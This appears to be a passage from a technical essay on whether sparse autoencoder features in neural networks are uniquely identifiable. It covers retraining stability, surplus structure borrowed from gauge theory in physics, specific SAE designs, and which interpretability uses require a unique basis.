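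These results count against the idea that SAE features depend entirely on the chosen dictionary size. They are weaker evidence that the atoms are the true sources. The theorem gives no value for C, so it does not predict 70 per cent rather than 20. PCA is also an easy baseline to beat, because its axes depend on the variances, which change with the text.

The matching threshold is also lenient. Suppose one of the two uniform sources is twice as large in a second data set, so the square becomes a rectangle. A method that whitens the data and maximizes kurtosis now returns atoms pointing at the new corners, such as (2, 1) instead of (1, 1). The cosine between the old and new atoms is 0.95, and it stays above 0.707 however much we stretch the square, so these wrong atoms would always pass. The true directions would not move at all, so a stricter comparison could distinguish them from the wrong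 atoms.

A third prediction, about feature hierarchies, is that a general feature replaced by narrower ones in medium-sized SAEs should return in larger ones. Peng and colleagues saw this pattern for words beginning with "a". But the dip at medium sizes went away when they let the smaller SAEs use as many active atoms as the largest, so it seems to have come from too strict a limit on active atoms.

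They describe atoms that mix several features as "molecules", which form when an SAE has too few atoms or is allowed to use too few at once. This is plausible and fits the earlier work on hedging and on sparsity set too low. However, nobody knows M or K for a real network, so one can blame almost any mismatch on having too few atoms or allowing too few at once.

For nested concepts, the theory does not fully determine a basis. If "dog" is active only when "animal" is, we can subtract any multiple of the animal direction from the dog atom and raise the coefficient of "animal" to compensate. Reconstruction stays perfect, and both atoms are active on the same inputs as before. Peng and colleagues therefore guarantee only that a large enough SAE recovers which inputs activate each nested feature, and the feature's direction remains partly undetermined.

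### Real relative to a model

A second view is that a feature is real relative to a class of models. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) argues that each type of SAE assumes a particular geometry of concepts, because its encoder determines the shape of the region in which an atom can be active. With ReLU, or JumpReLU (which also removes small positive values), this region is one side of a flat boundary, so an atom can isolate a concept only if a flat boundary separates that concept from the others. With TopK, atoms compete to be among the k that are active, and concepts must differ in angle. Because k is fixed, TopK also treats every concept as if it had the same number of dimensions.

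Hindupur and colleagues tested this on artificial clusters of points that stood for concepts. The best ReLU and JumpReLU atoms got a perfect score of 1 for detecting a linearly separable cluster, but at most 0.5 for one that no straight line could separate. In another test, the clusters had between 6 and 126 dimensions, and TopK explained 80 per cent of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's number of dimensions. They then designed an SAE called SpaDE, which measures how far an activation is from a set of learned points. SpaDE detected both kinds of cluster perfectly, though it sometimes split one cluster into two. It also makes an assumption about the data, that concepts are separated by distance.

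They write that an SAE "determines what can be seen at all". But they don't treat concepts as inventions, because they also hold that an SAE succeeds when its assumptions match the true structure of the data. On this view, the claim that a direction is a feature always depends on an unstated condition, such as "if concepts are linearly separable", and it is difficult to find out which condition holds. The failures were easy to see in the artificial data because its clusters were labelled.

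Nelson and colleagues avoid the condition by treating an SAE as a statistical estimator and asking only whether repeated training gives the same answer. They compare the SAE to a set of flat patches covering a curved surface. If the fit is close and the data are varied enough, repeated training will produce the same patches, even though the surface is not made of patches. A repeatable dictionary may therefore describe the activations accurately without listing their sources, like the straight line fitted to children's heights.

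Paulo and Belrose give up the claim that SAEs find a true decomposition. They trace that claim to the hope that SAEs could list every feature in a model, which might let us verify that the model will never lie. This hope seems to presuppose a unique, objective decomposition, and they take the differences between SAEs trained with different random seeds as evidence against one. They recommend treating SAE features as a "pragmatically useful decomposition of activation space", so that finding features means looking for useful ways to divide the space into categories, which can be divided again.

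The circularity objection does not apply to this view, because a division can be useful even if it wasn't there beforehand. But on this view we can't assume that a dictionary contains every feature, so if it has no atom for deception, we can't conclude that the model has no such feature.

A trained dictionary may also be little more useful than a partly random one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compared trained SAEs with versions whose directions or activation patterns were restricted to random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the trained SAEs, 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on causal editing. On artificial data, three of the four types of SAE tested explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true features. Good scores on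 such measures are therefore poor evidence for the sparse model, whichever view one takes of features.

### Which tests could fail?

A test of the assumption can avoid circularity only if its result would probably be different if the assumption were false. Retraining with a new seed doesn't meet this standard, and neither does repeating the analysis on new samples of the same kind. *Testing Independent Component Patterns by Inter-Subject or Inter-Session Consistency* describes a careful version of such repetition for brain imaging, which runs ICA separately on each person's data and accepts a component if it is more similar to a component from another person than chance would explain. This rules out accidents of one sample, but components will still pass if the same wrong assumption distorts them in the same way for every person.

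Surrogate data can do better. One surrogate replaces the data with Gaussian noise that has the same covariance. Another turns each whitened data point by its own random angle, which keeps its length but destroys any special axes. In the example, the average L1 penalties for two perpendicular atoms are:

| Data | Atoms | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform sources | True axes | 1.73 |
| Uniform sources | Diagonals | 1.63 |
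| Same points, each turned at random | Any | 1.69 |
| Gaussian | Any | 1.60 |
| Laplace sources | True axes | 1.41 |

A sparse model fits the diagonals better than the randomly turned points, so the data do have special directions. But it fits them worse than Gaussian noise, which should never happen if the data are sparse. The same comparison could be run on a network by training SAEs on both kinds of surrogate with the same settings. The earlier retraining test on a GPT-2 with random weights was a related control.

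A model's fit to new data is informative only when we compare it with models that make different assumptions. Suppose we fit three models to the square and measure how many bits each needs per point at the same fixed precision. The sparse model, which has independent Laplace sources, needs at least 4.30 bits. It fits worse than a Gaussian model, which has no special axes and needs 4.09. A model with uniform sources along the true axes needs 3.58. Eichhorn and colleagues made this kind of comparison and found that a spherical model fitted natural images better than ICA did.

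Leftover dependence also shows that the components along the diagonals are not independent. If u and v are these two components, each with variance one, the average of u²v² is 0.4, but independence would make it 1. In real data, some dependence remains even when the model is right. *Analysis of Residual Dependencies of Independent Components Extracted from fMRI Data* attributes part of it to noise and limited samples, so the measured value needs to be compared with simulations. This test suits ICA better than SAEs, because sparse dictionary learning doesn't assume independence. Dorrell's optimality conditions apply to SAEs, but absorbed features also satisfy them.

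Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence when their assumptions differ more. In language models, the features found by ICA and SAEs overlap more than expected by chance, but both methods favour rare, large values, so they could share an error. Agreement with a method that ignores the shape of the tails would be stronger evidence. One such method uses changes in variance between two collections of text, as economists do with shocks. If the first uniform source doubled in size in the second collection, this method would return the true axes, whereas a search for sparse values would return the diagonals.

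## Are the remaining freedoms of order, sign and scale harmless?

Even a method that finds the true axes doesn't determine the order, sign or scale of the sources. We have a similar freedom in describing electric potential, the energy a unit of charge would have at each point. We can say the terminals of a 9-volt battery are at 0 and 9 volts, or at 100 and 109. A lamp shines just as brightly either way, because the current depends only on the difference. Physicists use the term gauge symmetry for a change of description that leaves everything observable unchanged.

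The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gauge Theories in Physics* (2025) illustrates the same point with an experiment by Michael Faraday. Charging a hollow metal vessel raises the potential of everything inside it but has no physical effect on the contents, whereas raising the temperature would burn them. James Clerk Maxwell concluded that the potential was "a mere scientific concept". *The Gauge Argument*, by Gomes, Roberts and Butterfield, says philosophers generally agree that gauge symmetry arises when a theory has more variables than physical degrees of freedom.

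The philosopher Michael Redhead called the extra parts of such a description surplus structure. In a chapter of *Symmetries in Physics* (Brading and Castellani, 2003), he considers a mathematical structure that matches a physical one exactly but is part of a larger mathematical structure. The rest of the larger structure is surplus. For example, engineers calculate alternating currents with complex numbers, although the currents have only real values. Redhead adds that surplus can later turn out to be physical. Energy was at first only a mathematical aid in solving Newton's equations, but physicists came to count it as a physical quantity after they discovered that it is always conserved.

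Redhead describes two ways to deal with surplus structure. The first is to fix the free choices by an arbitrary convention, and the second is to use only quantities that do not depend on them.

### What the choices leave unchanged

Three features can be listed in 6 orders and given 8 combinations of signs, which makes 48 signed orderings. Each feature's vector can also have any nonzero length. All these choices describe the same three lines through the origin, so an identified dictionary amounts to an unordered set of lines. If coefficients must be positive, the signs are fixed and the dictionary amounts to an unordered set of rays, with only the 6 orders and the lengths left free.

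Under full rotational symmetry, the freedom is continuous and described by three angles. Whitened data then look like a ball instead of a cube, and no line is special because some rotation turns it into any other.

Leftover choices are harmless if they all describe the same lines, however many choices there are. The number of ways to order the atoms of a 4,096-atom dictionary and choose their signs has more than 14,000 digits, and all of them describe the same lines. The evenly filled hexagon has only a few tied pairs of axes, but these pairs are different lines, so its basis is ambiguous.

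The choice of sign and scale also doesn't affect a feature's contribution to an activation, which is its atom multiplied by its coefficient. But Forré lists one more freedom, the closest match to the zero of the potential. If the model includes a constant offset, x = As + μ, we can subtract any constant c from the sources and add Ac to the offset without changing x. ICA usually removes this freedom by giving every source a mean of zero. Without such a rule, only the difference between a feature's contributions to two activations is invariant, like the difference between two voltages.

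Order is the least troublesome freedom. Paulo and Belrose call it an "irrelevant permutation symmetry", because an SAE with shuffled atoms computes the same function and contains the same features. Matryoshka SAEs are a partial exception. Their first group of atoms has to reconstruct the activation on its own, so moving an atom from that group to a later one changes the loss, though the order within each group is still arbitrary.

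### One axis or two features?

Which end of a feature we call positive is a convention, as it is for electric charge. Nelson and colleagues give the example of an object's horizontal position in a picture. There is no reasonable way to decide whether it should increase to the left or to the right. But the two ends do differ, and a network may need to distinguish them. In an example from *AbsTopK* (Zhu, Khalili and Zhu, 2025), the sign of a gender feature determines whether the next word should be "king" or "queen".

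Forbidding negative coefficients goes further, because a concept with two opposite ends then needs two atoms. Zhu and colleagues show that this rule is separate from sparsity. They treat an SAE's encoder as one step of an algorithm that searches for a sparse code. The step takes a preliminary coefficient u and returns the v that minimises

½(v − u)² + λR(v)

where R is a sparsity penalty. Suppose that R is the absolute value of v, λ is 1 and v cannot be negative. The step then turns 3 into 2 and −5 into 0, which is a ReLU with its threshold raised to 1. If v may be negative, −5 becomes −4. JumpReLU and TopK follow from other sparsity penalties combined with the same ban on negative values. Without the ban, TopK becomes AbsTopK, which keeps the coefficients with the largest absolute values. For example, if only one of the coefficients 3, −5 and 1 may remain, TopK keeps 3 and AbsTopK keeps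 −5.

Zhu and colleagues compared AbsTopK with TopK and JumpReLU on four language models and seven probing and steering tasks, and AbsTopK did better. One of its atoms had a positive coefficient for "man" and a negative one for "woman". *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also argues against splitting such opposites into separate atoms, because it takes twice as many atoms and can break up a single coherent direction.

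But signed coefficients can merge features that should stay separate. For example, a signed dictionary would give a single atom to each pair of opposite features in the toy model of superposition. We can't tell from the activations alone whether a line carries one signed feature or two features that never occur together, because both produce the same data. Better reconstruction by a signed SAE wouldn't settle the question either, since it has twice as many rays to choose from as an unsigned SAE with the same number of atoms. We would need to know what later layers do with each end of the line. If one set of neurons responds only to the positive end, and another set with an unrelated function responds only to the negative end, it makes sense to count two features.

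Even when a feature is simply present or absent, its ray can depend on the text. Suppose nine tenths of a corpus is in English. An "English" atom with a coefficient of 1 whenever it is active has an average L1 penalty of 0.9. If the SAE instead adds the English direction to its constant offset and uses an atom pointing the opposite way for "not English", the reconstruction is the same but the penalty is only 0.1. In a corpus that is one tenth English, the "English" atom has the lower penalty, so SAEs trained on the two corpora would find opposite rays along the same line. Requiring positive coefficients assumes that each ray is a separate feature of the network, but which ray the SAE learns can depend on its objective for reasons unrelated to the network.

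### How long is an atom?

Paulo and Belrose point out that multiplying a ReLU neuron's input by a positive number and dividing its output by the same number doesn't change what the network computes. SAE training normally removes this freedom by giving every atom a length of one.

An SAE with an L1 penalty needs some rule about the length of its atoms. Otherwise it could make its atoms a hundred times longer and its coefficients a hundred times smaller, which would cut the penalty to a hundredth of its value without changing the reconstruction. In ICA, the corresponding rule is purely a convention, and one can fix the variance of each source instead.

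The choice of scaling rule matters when we compare features. Suppose that, with atoms of length one, an activation has a coefficient of 3 for "France" and 2 for "Paris", so "France" seems stronger. If the standard deviations of these coefficients over all text are 2 and 0.5, rescaling both features to have variance one changes the coefficients to 1.5 and 4, and "Paris" seems stronger. Steering has the same problem. Adding five units of each feature moves the activation equally far if the atoms have length one, but later layers may respond much more to one movement than the other. It is safer to specify the vector we add, or to measure its effect on the output.

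Length also depends on the coordinates we measure it in. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, multiplied a network's activations by an invertible matrix D and the next layer's weights by D⁻¹, which leaves the output unchanged. In a small network trained on images of digits, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between two activations changed by 0.13 on average. Each image's list of ten nearest neighbours also changed. On average, 72% of the images that appeared on either the old or the new list appeared on both. Cosine thresholds such as the 0.7 in the retraining experiments therefore depend on the coordinates.

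A change like this can even alter which atoms have the lower L1 penalty in an SAE. In the earlier example with two uniform sources, the penalty was 1.73 for atoms along the true axes and 1.63 for atoms along the diagonals. If we stretch the activations threefold along one true axis and reduce the next layer's weights to match, the network still computes the same function. But the true axes now have the lower penalty, at 3.46 compared with 3.65 for the stretched diagonals.

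A transformer's residual stream can be stretched less freely. A stretch would change the size that RMSNorm divides by, and by different factors for different activations, so the next weights couldn't undo it. Ordinary length therefore has some basis in the network itself. Cain suggests whitening as a standard choice of coordinates, but the covariance depends on the text, so whitening would make lengths and angles depend on it too.

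### Should we keep only the subspace?

When retrained SAEs find the same subspace but different atoms within it, one could treat the subspace as the real unit and the atoms as surplus structure. Philosophers of physics disagree about whether surplus structure should always be removed from a theory.

Weatherall (2015), in *Understanding Gauge*, compares a version of electromagnetism that describes the world by potentials with one that uses electric and magnetic fields. Many different potentials correspond to the same fields, so if the fields contain everything observable, the version with potentials has excess structure. But dropping the potentials creates a difficulty with the Aharonov–Bohm effect, in which electrons pass on either side of a shielded coil. The magnetic field is zero everywhere they go, yet changing the current in the coil shifts the pattern they form on a screen. The potential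 outside the coil does change, and Redhead sees this as an argument for treating the potential as real, even though it began as surplus.

Bradley and Weatherall (2019), in *On Representational Redundancy, Surplus Structure, and the Hole Argument*, distinguish excess structure from freedom of choice. Suppose we use a plane with no marked directions to represent the points of the compass. Any arrow could stand for north because the plane has so little structure, and marking one arrow in advance would add structure. In another example, which they credit to James Ladyman, we model colourless gas particles as coloured billiard balls. The colours are excess structure, and we can drop them without losing anything.

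By this standard, the atoms an SAE places on an evenly filled circle of hues resemble the colours. Two dictionaries that differ by a rotation count as different, although they describe the activations equally well. If we drop the atoms and keep only the plane, we lose too much, because the plane doesn't record that the data form a circle rather than, say, a square. The unit would have to be the plane together with the shape of the data in it. In GPT-2, where the unstable atoms spread over hundreds of dimensions, we learn very little from the subspace alone.

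In *Why surplus structure is not superfluous*, Nguyen, Teh and Wells (2017) argue that physicists need the transformations between equivalent descriptions in order to join local descriptions into a global one. For example, no single smooth potential can describe a magnetic monopole over a whole sphere. Physicists instead cover the sphere with two patches, each with its own potential, and use a gauge transformation to relate the potentials where the patches overlap. If we kept only what all equivalent potentials on a patch have in common, we would lose that transformation. Bradley and Weatherall accept that the transformation is indispensable but deny that it is surplus structure in the usual sense, so the dispute is partly about terminology.

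A similar need arises when we follow a concept through a network. Suppose two successive layers each represent hue as a circle in a plane, and the second layer rotates the circle by 40 degrees. The axes we choose in each plane are arbitrary, but we need the map between the planes to know which point in the second corresponds to red in the first. Without these maps, a list of subspaces could not explain how the network computes anything.

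### A symmetry of the estimate

The analogy with physics fails in one important respect. No measurement described by the theory of electricity could reveal a true zero of potential, but the freedom to rotate atoms within a plane of hues comes from how we estimate them. The SAE's loss is the same for every rotation, yet the network may still treat some directions differently. For instance, a later neuron might respond only to red. If we turned the activations in this plane by 30 degrees and left the weights alone, the network might describe red things as orange.

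Networks have a gauge symmetry in which the residual stream rotates together with the matrices that read from it and write to it. Because the weights rotate with the activations, a neuron that responds only to red still does so after the rotation.

An estimation symmetry can also disappear when we change the method or the data. If we can't identify the axes from kurtosis, we may be able to identify them from a higher moment, or by comparing two collections of text in which the sources' variances change unequally. A subspace that one method cannot divide may therefore still consist of separate features.

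One could test whether the network itself has axes in such a plane by moving activations around the circle and measuring how later layers respond. If the response changes at the same rate all the way round, the plane has no special directions for the network either. Abrupt changes at particular angles would suggest that it has some. Bhalla and colleagues saw Llama's output change smoothly, which is evidence against abrupt boundaries but does not show that every direction is alike.

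## Should interpretability methods carry identifiability guarantees?

A guarantee could be a proof that every successful training run finds the same features or a measurement showing that several runs did. Song and colleagues mainly want the measurement, as a standard test for every SAE. Nelson and colleagues also want SAEs designed so that a uniqueness theorem applies to them.

Song and colleagues argue for consistent features on practical grounds. If two laboratories find different features in the same model, neither can check the other's explanations or reuse its labels. A language model rated the descriptions of two features from different runs 8.3 out of 10 for similarity of meaning when the features' cosine similarity was above 0.58, and 1.7 when it was below 0.11.

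Repeatability also helps when the data are private. If a hospital publishes a dictionary but not the records used to learn it, outsiders can't look at the examples that activate a feature. But if the feature appeared in several runs, they at least know it isn't a product of one random seed. Steering a model or removing a bias from it also assumes that the chosen feature is well defined.

Nelson and colleagues call identifiability a "bare minimum" for anyone who wants to uncover a model's true mechanism, because two SAEs that give different mechanisms can't both be correct. That follows only if the two descriptions conflict. Two different sets of axes, for example, can both correctly describe an evenly filled circle of hues. The argument is stronger for scientific uses. If a biologist tests every atom in an SAE's dictionary for a link with a disease, a link found with one dictionary may not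 appear with another.

### Methods built for stability

Nelson and colleagues' identifiable SAE, or iSAE, changes an ordinary TopK SAE in three ways. First, it allows negative coefficients, so the dictionary doesn't need pairs of opposite atoms, which the uniqueness theorems can't handle. Second, it adds a penalty for similar atoms that might be active together. For each input, it takes the 2k atoms with the largest preliminary coefficients and applies the earlier measure of how far atoms are from perpendicular, tr(G²)/2k − 1, where G is the matrix of their inner products. Third, one version replaces the one-step encoder with five steps of the form

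z ← AbsTopK(Sz + W(x − b))

starting from z = 0. The first step is the usual encoder. In later steps, the learned matrix S can correct each coefficient for interference from atoms that are already active.

On synthetic data with 4,096 random atoms, the three changes together worked almost perfectly. The average similarity between matched atoms rose from 0.61 to 0.999, and the overlap between the sets of active atoms rose from 11 to 99.7 per cent. The results for Pythia-160M were less clear:

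| SAE | Mean squared error | Similarity of matched atoms | Overlap of active atoms |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.813 | 40% |
| With negative coefficients | 0.177 | 0.873 | 63% |
| With the penalty as well | 0.179 | 0.858 | 53% |
| With the five-step encoder as well | 0.148 | 0.797 | 38% |

No version improved both the reconstruction and the stability of the dictionary. Negative coefficients alone produced most of the gain in stability. Adding the penalty reduced that gain, although in the vision model DINOv2 it increased the overlap of active atoms from 52 to 59 per cent. The five-step encoder gave the best reconstruction and the least repeatable dictionary in both models. Nelson and colleagues suspect that training fails to find the best solution. The five-step encoder also did worst at removing a misleading cue from a classifier, scoring 0.29 compared with 0.38 for TopK. However,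 they think this test may favour SAEs in which a coefficient of zero means that a concept is absent.

Even with the five-step encoder, the reconstruction error is far above the limit in the uniqueness theorem behind iSAE, so the theorem doesn't yet apply to the SAEs designed to meet its conditions. Nelson and colleagues don't claim that their SAEs recover the true features, or that the stability would hold on other data.

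Fel, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *Archetypal SAE*, tie the atoms to the data instead. Each atom has to lie in the convex hull of the activations, which is the set of all their weighted averages. To keep this affordable, they first reduce the activations to 32,000 cluster centres. The dictionary is then

D = WC + Λ

where the rows of C are the centres and the rows of D are the atoms. Each row of W contains non-negative weights that add up to one, and Λ is a small correction that lets the atoms move slightly outside the hull.

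In DINOv2, this raised the average similarity between runs from 0.54 for TopK to 0.93, while the variance explained hardly changed (89.5 and 89.3 per cent). They also tested the method on collages of four objects, where they knew what each picture contained. The best atom for each object detected it with 94 per cent accuracy, compared with 81 per cent for TopK. This is more informative than agreement between runs, because it compares the atoms with something outside the SAE. (With 20 possible objects, always guessing "absent" would already be right 80 per cent of the time.)

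However, part of the stability may come from a shared starting point. In Fel and colleagues' published pseudocode, W starts as the identity matrix and Λ as zero, so every atom starts on a cluster centre. Runs that use the same centres therefore start from the same dictionary. Requiring atoms to lie in the hull may also exclude very little, because Fel and colleagues standardise the activations. This puts the origin inside the hull as long as the centres span the space, and a short enough atom can then point in any direction. Without this centring, the constraint can exclude a true feature. If "dog" never occurs without "animal", and their feature directions are d and a, the activations are 0, a and a + d, and no weighted average of these points lies along d.

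The archetypal dictionary also has very similar atoms. Its coherence, the largest similarity between two atoms, was 0.97, compared with 0.73 for TopK. Nelson and colleagues' theory requires dissimilar atoms, at least among those that are active together, because similar atoms make it hard to tell which one is present. So a method can make the dictionary more repeatable while making the codes more ambiguous.

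A simpler method is Jedryszek and Crook's weight penalty, which made runs agree more but left few atoms alive. They also report that it raised the success rate of steering from 6.3 to 13.0 per cent, counting only features with a valid automatic description. In the penalised SAE, only 185 of the 300 sampled features had one. If we count the other 115 as failures, the success rate is 8.0 per cent, and the difference from 6.3 could easily be chance.

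Chen and colleagues prove that training itself finds the features, whereas most uniqueness theorems only describe the best solution. Their method divides the SAE's units into ten groups, with target activation rates from 10 per cent down to 0.1 per cent. Every 50 training steps, it lowers the offset of any unit that is active more often than its target and raises the offset of any unit that is almost never active. More common features should end up in groups with higher targets.

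The proof covers a simplified version with one group and fixed offsets, so no adaptation takes place. It assumes random Gaussian feature directions and an output so small that the units don't affect one another during training. If each activation contains three equally strong features and each unit is active 1 per cent of the time, the theorem also requires roughly 100³, or a million, SAE units per feature, although fewer than three per feature were enough in the synthetic experiments.

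In the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B, the full method reconstructed activations about as well as TopK and gave more repeatable features. An L1 penalty gave even more repeatable features in three of four comparisons, but its reconstruction was worse. These comparisons covered only about the top 200 or 33 of 66,000 units (0.3 or 0.05 per cent).

SAEs without any such design can also be fairly stable. Gerasimov and colleagues compared JumpReLU and TopK SAEs that each explained 90.2 per cent of the variance in GPT-2's activations, with 93 and 80 active atoms respectively. Only 4 per cent of the JumpReLU atoms were unstable, compared with 12 per cent for TopK. But JumpReLU was no more stable than TopK in Fel and colleagues' tests on DINOv2, so a method's stability in one model may not carry over to another.

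### What a guarantee can hide

Each of these theorems holds only under certain conditions, which are easy to omit when repeating the result. Suppose a developer certifies a dictionary as identifiable, using a theorem which assumes that features rarely occur together. In the training text, however, deception occurs almost only in role-play, so the assumption fails and every run learns one atom for both. The certificate is then worse than having none, because it gives an auditor who might have questioned the atom a reason to accept it as unique.

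Researchers can also make runs agree without learning anything about the network, most easily by reusing the same random seed. For an evenly filled circle of hues, they could require the first atom to point at red. Every run would then return the same axes, even though other axes would fit the data equally well. Another method, Mutual Feature Regularization, trains several SAEs at once and pushes them towards the same features. Song and colleagues object that it treats the symptom rather than the cause. The same objection applies to any method that gains its stability by choosing among equally good dictionaries.

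Gerasimov and colleagues' dictionary of pooled stable atoms is a milder case. It did about as well as an ordinary SAE on standard benchmarks. But with further training, some of its atoms moved towards directions that reappear less often, which suggests that those directions help with reconstruction. A dictionary that leaves them out is more repeatable partly because it no longer shows where the ambiguity was.

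Uniqueness may not be worth pursuing if SAE features are only a useful way to divide up activation space, as Paulo and Belrose hold. Song and colleagues reply that such a division is more useful if its parts are stable. They accept a single run for exploration, but want anyone making claims about causes or safety to state how much stability is enough and show that the features have it. This is a good argument for measuring stability, but it gives no reason to force features to be stable.

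They also argue that explanations of larger mechanisms are suspect if the features they are built from change from run to run. That seems right when an explanation names particular features, but some conclusions don't refer to particular features. *PhysSAE* (2026) studied networks trained to solve differential equations and found that matched atoms from different SAEs had an average similarity of only about 0.35. Yet a measure of how localised the causal effects were stayed stable across separately trained networks. Comparing this measure across several SAEs for the same network would test more directly whether such conclusions hold when the features change.

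If many concepts are curved manifolds, as Bhalla and colleagues argue, a guarantee for single atoms may be the wrong goal. They suggest that steering along one atom often works badly because it pushes the activation off the manifold. A guarantee could instead cover the subspace that contains the manifold, but this is also hard to obtain. For a manifold in a plane, their theorem requires every pair of atoms in the dictionary to have a similarity below 1/3. In Fel and colleagues' comparison, the lowest coherence, meaning the largest similarity between any two atoms in a dictionary, was 0.56.

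### Weaker promises

One compromise is to report a stability score for each feature, as Gerasimov and colleagues do. Users could then rely on the features that nearly always reappear when the dictionary is retrained and treat the rest with caution, even if the dictionary as a whole is only moderately stable.

The scores need a fair number of runs. An atom that reappears in three quarters of runs has a 24 per cent chance of appearing in all of five further runs, so five runs can't reliably distinguish it from an atom that always reappears. With 20 runs, that chance falls to 0.3 per cent. Song and colleagues also want scores broken down by how often features are active. This matters for safety because an average over thousands of common features could hide poor agreement on a few rare but dangerous ones.

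Researchers could instead claim to identify only subspaces. For hue, they would publish the plane and the shape of the data in it, and say that the atoms within the plane are a choice. They could check the claim by measuring the angles between the planes found in different runs. The difficulty is that existing methods are imperfect at deciding which atoms belong together. The claim is also worth little unless the subspaces are small.

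The third option is to publish the assumptions with a test of each, as economists increasingly do. For an SAE that relies on Nelson and colleagues' theorem, the list might be:

| Assumption | Possible test |
|---|---|
| The activations are sparse | Train the same SAE on Gaussian data with the same covariance |
| Active atoms occur in varied combinations | Look for atoms that never occur without some other atom |
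| Atoms active together are easy to tell apart | Find the smallest eigenvalue of G, as well as the average |
| The reconstruction is close enough | Compare the largest error with the theorem's limit |
| The text covers the intended use | Repeat the analysis on text from that use |

Current SAEs would fail the fourth test, and users are better off knowing this than seeing only the word "identifiable". The tests can reveal a bad guarantee, but passing all five wouldn't prove that the atoms are the true basis. After absorption, for example, the atoms for "dog" and "animal other than a dog" never occur together, so they would pass the second test even though the original features would fail it.

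Of the three, reporting stability per feature seems the easiest to adopt now, because it needs only more training runs and no theory. But it cannot reveal errors that all runs share, so claims about what a network really represents also need the list of assumptions.

### Which uses need a unique basis?

Listing everything a model represents requires a unique basis, or at least unique subspaces. If two equally good dictionaries contain different features, neither list can be complete, and the number of features depends on which dictionary one trains. Showing that a model has no feature for deception also requires this uniqueness, although even a unique dictionary could miss a rare feature.

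Sharing labels requires only that a method recover the same atoms each time, whether or not they are the network's own units. Removing a concept from a model requires identifying the whole subspace that carries it, and any set of axes for that subspace will do.

A method can find a useful direction without an identifiability guarantee. For example, a company that wants to detect harmful requests can take a direction from an SAE, ICA or a labelled probe, and measure how many harmful requests the direction catches and how many harmless ones it flags. The company can still use that direction if another works equally well. The greater risk is that the direction stops working on unfamiliar requests, and a proof that it was unique on the training text wouldn't prevent that.
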